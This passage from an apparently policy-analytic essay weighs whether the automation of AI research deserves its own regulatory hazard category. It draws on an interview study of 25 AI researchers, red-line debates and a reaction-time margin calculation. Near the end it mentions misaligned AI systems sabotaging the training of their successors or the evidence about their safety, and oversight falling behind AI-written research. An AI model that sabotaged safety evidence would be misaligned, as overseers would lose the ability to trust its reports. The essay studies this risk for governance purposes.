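AI might also help with negotiation. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which AI helped people find common ground in political discussions. But a mediator is most useful to people who want a compromise, and a senator who gains from blocking a bill may not want one.

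Governments also tend to adopt new tools slowly. When a company uses its best model internally for months before releasing it, research benefits from the model before governance can. A law could give officials early access to such models, but it would then have to address internal deployment anyway.

### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers about many of these questions in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, and nine were academics. The sample was not random, because Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and others through personal contacts and recommendations. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to take part.

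Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eighteen described it as a "meta risk" that would amplify other dangers, 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, and six raised the concentration of power. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, although 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. At least 11 must therefore have ranked the risk among the most severe despite their doubts about explosive growth.

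The paper gives two counts of how many people expected secrecy. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. In the results, only 20 people gave a clear answer about models able to do AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. One author grouped the themes alone, and an AI model classified people's positions for the charts, so small differences between the counts mean little.

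The participants agreed much less about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. A forecasting researcher explained that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger people have in mind. Anthropic had a similar problem when it had to clarify what it meant by doubling progress. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Others thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance.

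They also worried that a red line could block useful work if drawn too early and would be worthless if drawn too late. Another frontier researcher imagined AI reaching a threshold with little consequence, in which case a ban would have stopped progress for no reason. But a former frontier researcher, who called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", saw an advantage in crude rules.

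Many of the doubters preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on research automation and more information about internal models. Five clearly favoured it over fixed thresholds, often before being asked about it. They spoke a year before METR's assessment, and some may have changed their minds since. Their position would still allow a separate category if its duties were to report and to keep people in charge, with no fixed limit on research.

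### The premise that is still missing

One participant, a researcher at a nonprofit, said automated research "just speeds up other threat models." If that is all it does, this doesn't show that it needs a separate category. Speed would make every risk worse, but that is an equally good reason to make institutions faster or existing thresholds stricter.

The law sometimes limits a thing that only makes other harms worse. Driving fast injures nobody by itself, but governments set speed limits because it makes crashes more likely and more severe, and drivers cannot react any faster at high speed. But police can measure a car's speed accurately, whereas METR's methods gave estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic. Institutions can also shorten their reaction times more easily than drivers can.

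Nuclear inspections account for speed without a separate hazard category. The International Atomic Energy Agency has traditionally aimed to check unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month and low-enriched uranium about once a year, because a country would need much longer to make a weapon from low-enriched uranium. The hazard in both cases is a nuclear weapon. Similarly, as research speeds up, a regulator could test models for dangerous biological abilities more often or set a lower threshold for those abilities.

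How much lower the threshold must be depends on how fast the regulator responds. If a response takes *T* years and AI progress runs at *s* times its old pace, the threshold must come before the danger by at least *s* × *T* years of progress at the old pace. The table uses the 23-week fast response from the earlier example and a law that takes two years.

| Response time | Margin at factor 2 | Margin at factor 4 | Margin at factor 10 |
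|---|---|---|---|
| 23 weeks | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 4.4 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 20 years |

A margin of 20 years would be useless because it would cover almost every AI system. Margins of one to four years look manageable, though they would cover some harmless models. Governments could therefore deal with the gap by tightening their existing thresholds if the factor is about 2, as METR estimates, but at a factor of 10 they would also have to respond within months.

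The calculation does support one duty specific to research automation, which is reporting how fast research is going. Regulators cannot choose the right margin without this information, and companies hold most of it, so a law would have to require them to share it.

A hazard category with its own limits is justified only if automating research also damages something the other rules depend on, and making those rules faster or stricter would not repair the damage. The shrinking decision window is another description of the gap in time, so it does not meet this condition. Faster or stricter rules still work until the window becomes shorter than any institution's fastest response.

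The limit on how much AI-written work people can check justifies a separate hazard category. Rules on biological weapons or cyberattacks depend on tests of what a model can do. Suppose AI agents write such a test, run it and summarise the results, and a mistake in their grading program makes a dangerous model look harmless. Halving the score at which the rules apply would not help if the model's score is close to zero. A faster regulator would not help either, because it would only receive the wrong result sooner. Somebody has to find the mistake, and the more research AI systems produce, the smaller the share people can check.

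The loss of understanding strengthens this premise, because extra reviewers are of little use if none of them can judge the work. Comprehension audits would address the problem directly, and they apply to research whether or not it has an obvious connection with weapons.

A hazard category based on limited checking would set thresholds for how much important research people had checked and understood. A company could cross those thresholds without improving its models any faster than before, so the category would not be about speed.

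Sceptics could answer that Anthropic already has a category for misaligned AI systems that might sabotage the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. Much of the danger would fit there, but the honest mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues describe would not, because they involve no sabotage. A government could widen the category to include them. The premise that oversight will fall behind could also turn out to be false. By the earlier estimates, AI agents might write about twice as much as people can check, or more than 100,000 times as much. Even a large gap could be closed by AI reviewers that people had good reason to trust.
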